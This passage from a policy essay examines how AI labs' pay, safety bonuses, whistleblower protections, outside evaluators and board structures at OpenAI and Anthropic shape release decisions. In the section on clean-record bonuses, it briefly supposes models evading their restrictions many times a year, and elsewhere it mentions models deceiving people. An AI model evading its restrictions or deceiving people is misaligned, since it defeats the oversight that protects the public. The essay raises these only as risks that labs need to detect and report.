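Companies are usually late to take back pay. Wells Fargo's board took back another $75 million from two former executives in April 2017, after years in which staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. American listing rules now require companies to recover executives' bonuses based on misstated financial results, even if the executive did nothing wrong. The rules don't apply to ordinary researchers, or to pay earned by releasing a dangerous model.

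A lab that wrote its own clawback would have to decide which of the hundreds of people behind a model were responsible for an accident. Staff who expected to lose money if a fault was discovered would have a reason to hide it, so the lab would need to exempt anyone who reported the fault promptly. The lab could also punish critics under a vague clause about harming the company. A clawback also can't deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that would leave nobody to enforce it.

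Deferring pay also makes it more expensive to leave if researchers must stay to receive it. If the $8 million grant vested over eight years instead of four, a researcher who left after two years would give up $6 million instead of $4 million. Deferral that made researchers more careful about accidents would therefore also discourage them from resigning over an accident.

A lab can largely avoid this by separating vesting from payment. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year in deferred cash, which belongs to them as soon as they earn it but arrives five years later. They lose it only if a model they approved causes a serious accident. They gain nothing from a higher share price and can resign at any time without losing the money. They might become too cautious, because an accident would lose them money but a successful release would earn them nothing extra. People with little savings would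 also struggle to wait five years, so most of their pay would still have to arrive monthly.

| Design | Problem addressed | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for evaluators | Altered beliefs, cost of dissent | Indirect, from experiments on biased advice | Managers who own shares still control careers |
| Giving pledges | Personal gain from a launch | One person's account and simple calculations | Donors may still want the price to rise, especially with matching |
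| Donation-based pay | Changed moral meaning | Small gains in effort, but fewer people opt in | Larger donations add little motivation |
| Vesting after a safety resignation | Cost of dissent | Studies of vesting and departures | Hard to verify motives, and worried staff may leave |
| Diversification | Altered beliefs, cost of dissent | No direct test | Sales after a launch reduce exposure to accidents |
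| Capped returns | Reward for hurrying | OpenAI's history only | The company can raise or remove the cap |
| Longer deferral | Selling before harm appears | Mixed, from banking | Leaving costs more if the pay depends on staying |
| Clawbacks | Selling before harm appears | Some reduction in risk-taking in the laboratory | Staff may hide faults |

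## Rewarding safety work and separating safety decisions from profit

A lab could also reward safety work directly, because in the multitasking model researchers do less of it when only capability work is rewarded. Deciding what to reward is difficult, however, since there is no record of the accidents that safety work prevents.

### Bonuses for a clean record

Some factories pay a bonus when workers report few injuries. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that 22% of American manufacturers did this. A worker can earn the bonus by being careful or by not mentioning a sprained wrist, and keeping quiet is easier. If one report costs the whole team its bonus, workers also have a reason to discourage each other from reporting.

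For *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed 110 workers at three industrial plants whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said they had lost working time or been put on restricted duties because of one. Some feared reprisals, and others thought pain was a normal part of the job. We can't tell from the study how much bonuses add to under-reporting, since managers who dislike bad news can silence people without paying them.

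A similar bonus at an AI lab could hide a growing problem. Suppose models evade their restrictions 100 times a year and staff report 80 of those cases. The lab then introduces a bonus for keeping reported cases low. The next year there are 120 cases, but staff report only 48. Management sees a 40% drop in reported cases, although actual cases have risen by 20%.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because the company as a whole had done well on the measures in its bonus formula, which were the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents. The executives gave the bonuses away after public criticism. An AI lab that measured safety by counting leaked customer records and offensive answers could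 likewise record excellent results shortly before losing control of a model.

Rewarding reports avoids some of these problems. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental rule-breaking if the pilot files a report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports without paying for any of them, so protection from punishment may matter more than money.

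Anthropic and OpenAI have each already offered outsiders up to $25,000 for ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Paying staff for each report is riskier, because they could send in trivial faults or save up serious ones until the payment rose. It would also mean paying for something that many of them now do out of duty. A lab could instead reward staff for completing a set of tests, whatever the results, provided that someone outside the team chooses the tests. Otherwise the team could pick tests that are quick to run and unlikely to find anything.

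### Executive bonuses at Microsoft and Boeing

Two large American companies tied pay to safety or security in 2024, both after embarrassing failures. After a government review blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to officials' email accounts, the company based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity and made security part of every employee's performance review.

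Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay was still $79 million, mostly in shares, so the reduction equaled about 7% of it. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organizations' systems. This doesn't prove that the bonuses failed, because nobody knows how many other attacks the company prevented.

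Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Safety and quality now determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division, where financial results used to determine three-quarters of it. In October 2025 the regulator let Boeing build 42 of the aircraft a month instead of 38, which suggests quality had improved. But the regulator had also been inspecting Boeing's factories much more closely, so we can't tell what the bonuses contributed.

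As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a bonus formula tied to safety results. Such a bonus would be very small compared with the founders' shareholdings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) puts Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million. If a fifth of that depended on safety, Amodei could lose about $3.6 million by neglecting safety, while a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price from the listing price would cost him about $2 billion before any donations. Safety bonuses make more sense for managers without large shareholdings, who care more about this year's bonus.

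### Letting researchers fail for a while

Annual targets suit much safety research badly because researchers are looking for methods that may not exist. If a project has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, a lab that continues it for five years instead of giving up after one raises the chance of success to 41%.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, is the best-known study of patience in research funding, and compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time. It is forgiving at the first review and gives researchers time to wind down their work if it drops them. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health are shorter, fund a specified project and are much harder to renew after a failure.

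The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, the economists estimated that the institute's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The supported scientists also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment, as we would expect if they were taking more risks.

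But the institute chose its scientists, and may have spotted promise that their earlier papers did not reveal. It also gave them money and prestige as well as patience. A laboratory experiment avoids these problems. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Those who received a share of the profits from only the last ten rounds explored more and found the best strategy more often than those who received a share from all 20.

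A lab could apply this by judging safety researchers over several years and promoting people for well-designed work that found nothing. It could also let them publish negative results, so they can build a reputation that doesn't depend on product launches. Five years is a long time in AI, so two or three may be more realistic. Long review periods also suit exploratory research better than release testing, where a team that keeps missing dangerous behaviour needs attention immediately.

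### Rewards for exposing wrongdoing

Employees expose a lot of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed as a result.

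Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can claim part of what it recovers, and such claims are common in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the health care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

Rewards can also discourage people from reporting misconduct. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to hypothetical cases of illegal conduct at work under different laws. Rewards mattered most when people did not find the misconduct very offensive. When they did, a legal duty to report could work as well without any money, and offering a reward sometimes made them less likely to say they would report. But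 *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo that used real payments, found that rewards increased whistleblowing and did not substantially crowd out other motives.

Most lab researchers would presumably find it deeply offensive to release a model that might kill people. If Feldman and Lobel are right, they need protection more than a reward. But a researcher with $4 million of unvested shares has more to lose than most employees in these studies. A law could require the lab to replace any shares the researcher lost by reporting. This would remove the penalty for speaking up, and colleagues would be less likely to see the shares as a bounty.

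Some AI researchers can already earn a reward for reporting that their company misled investors about safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of penalties above $1 million. If Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests and paid a $100 million penalty, the employee who reported it could receive $10–30 million. An employee would receive nothing for reporting that a model was dangerous if Anthropic had described the model accurately.

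### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

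The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not qualify. It applies to reports made to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists or the public, and employees receive no reward for reporting.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect a wider range of workers across the country, including those who report a substantial danger that breaks no law, and would bar employers from making staff sign these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law.

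The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, former staff and contractors, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. The report must concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach. The directive offers no reward either.

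Neither the Californian nor the European law would restore the value of a researcher's shares if a justified warning made the price fall.

### Testing by people the lab doesn't choose

A lab can also take some safety decisions away from people who profit from a release. It can pay evaluators in cash instead of stock, but they still work for the company. An outside tester who wants the company's business may have just as much reason to please it.

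An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this problem can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

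The regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who chose the auditor. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people, and rechecking works only when there is a correct reading to compare with. But AI labs mostly choose their own outside testers, decide what access to give them and can decline to invite them back. A shared fund, with a public body assigning the testers, would remove this pressure to please the labs.

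Inspectors can also work inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They normally stay at one site for no more than seven years, so that they don't become too close to its staff. The commission also bars its employees from owning shares in many companies it regulates. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own staff carried out some safety checks on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 survey said they had felt undue pressure. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators. Their independence will depend largely on who pays them and whether they can report to anyone outside the company.

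Suppose managers who own company shares would wrongly clear 30% of dangerous models and an independent evaluator would wrongly clear 10%. If a release needs approval from both, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 3% of dangerous models get through. If the evaluator sees only the evidence that managers found reassuring, their mistakes will overlap and the figure will be much higher. A second approval also delays some safe models. If managers wrongly block 5% of safe models and the evaluator wrongly blocks 15%, requiring both approvals will needlessly delay about 19%.

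### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

An evaluator's warning matters only if somebody has the power to act on it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Above them, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

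This is an unusually direct power, but the foundation owns 26% of the company. That stake was worth $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, so a delay that cut the valuation by 10% would cost the foundation $13 billion it could have spent on good causes. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap somewhat. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

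### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gave a similar role to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors accountable to the public, and the trust is supposed to supply that accountability. Its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees must serve a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries.

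The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Their special share lets them elect four of the company's seven directors.

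The seven founders control a different special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and so lets them choose who fills the other three seats. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits them |
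|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on the risks from rivals' AI |
| Four of seven directors | The trust | One seat needs further approval |
| Three of seven directors | The founders | Most of them must agree |
| Ending the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Any founder can refuse |

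The trust therefore can't normally stop a release itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the model might be released before that happened. The first row of the table shows the exception, which *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) takes from Anthropic's safety policy. The trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. Competition makes this argument the most tempting one, so a veto makes sense there, but management could avoid it by giving a different main reason for proceeding.

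Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trust has also not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

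Ending the trust has become harder for outside investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the trust because stockholders could apparently overrule it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Anthropic has now published the trust agreement, and NPR reports that ending the trust requires every founder's consent, so investors can no longer do it alone. The founders could still end it with enough support. If each of the seven had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, all of them would agree only 21% of the time. But their choices would probably not be independent, because they are close colleagues, two are siblings, and they would all lose money from the same delay.

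In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes do protect the company from investors who want faster releases. But Mowshowitz emphasizes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. None of the four trustees is mainly known for research on controlling AI, although a trustee can hire advisers. Frazier called choosing trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

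Employees can vote through another special class of share, but only on a few matters. They lose those shares if they join a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% stake would be worth $150 billion. Non-voting shares make the required stake somewhat smaller, but hardly anyone could hold enough.

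A company also needs to be able to afford a safety delay. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, boards ask how much a 90-day delay would cost, including its effect on staff pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, almost eight times its third-quarter revenue, so a delay of that length would not bankrupt it. But Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding from Google, which has no vote on the release.

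### When a good mission excuses bad conduct

A company's good purpose can make its staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than a thousand online workers for a transcription job and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. About a fifth more workers took their pay without doing the job properly when they knew about the charity. The effect was strongest when the employer said the gift was made on the workers' behalf. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which the gift made workers feel they had already done some good.

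Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later corrected the results for publication bias and estimated effects between about zero and 0.18. The online workers were also doing a small job for an employer they would never meet, and shirking on a transcription is very different from hiding a dangerous test result.

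The worry still applies to a lab whose staff believe they are protecting humanity. If moral licensing is real, a strong reputation for safety could make people less careful. Someone who works for the most careful company, for example, may find it easier to skip one test before a launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

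This is a reason to rely on rules more than on good motives. If a company can't release a model until an outside evaluator has signed a report, that rule applies equally to a researcher who has lost interest in safety, one who has talked themselves into thinking the model is safe and one who is afraid of losing shares. Managers don't have to find out which one they are dealing with. A rule written before the results arrive is also harder to reinterpret to reach a convenient conclusion.

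Rules can make people less willing to do more than is required. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one person decide how much to give another. People gave about 23 units on average when free to choose, but about 17.5 when the other person had required at least 10. A later replication found weaker effects. If a lab checked every step of its researchers' work, they might make less effort to catch problems the rules don't cover.

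Rules also depend on people who want to keep them. Anthropic wrote its 2023 pledge on safeguards in advance and then dropped it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, shortly before a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. They also had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself, and an independent review found that the dismissal was about trust, not safety. But a board that blocked a launch could face the same revolt, and staff would have to decide whether to support it while their own shares were falling.
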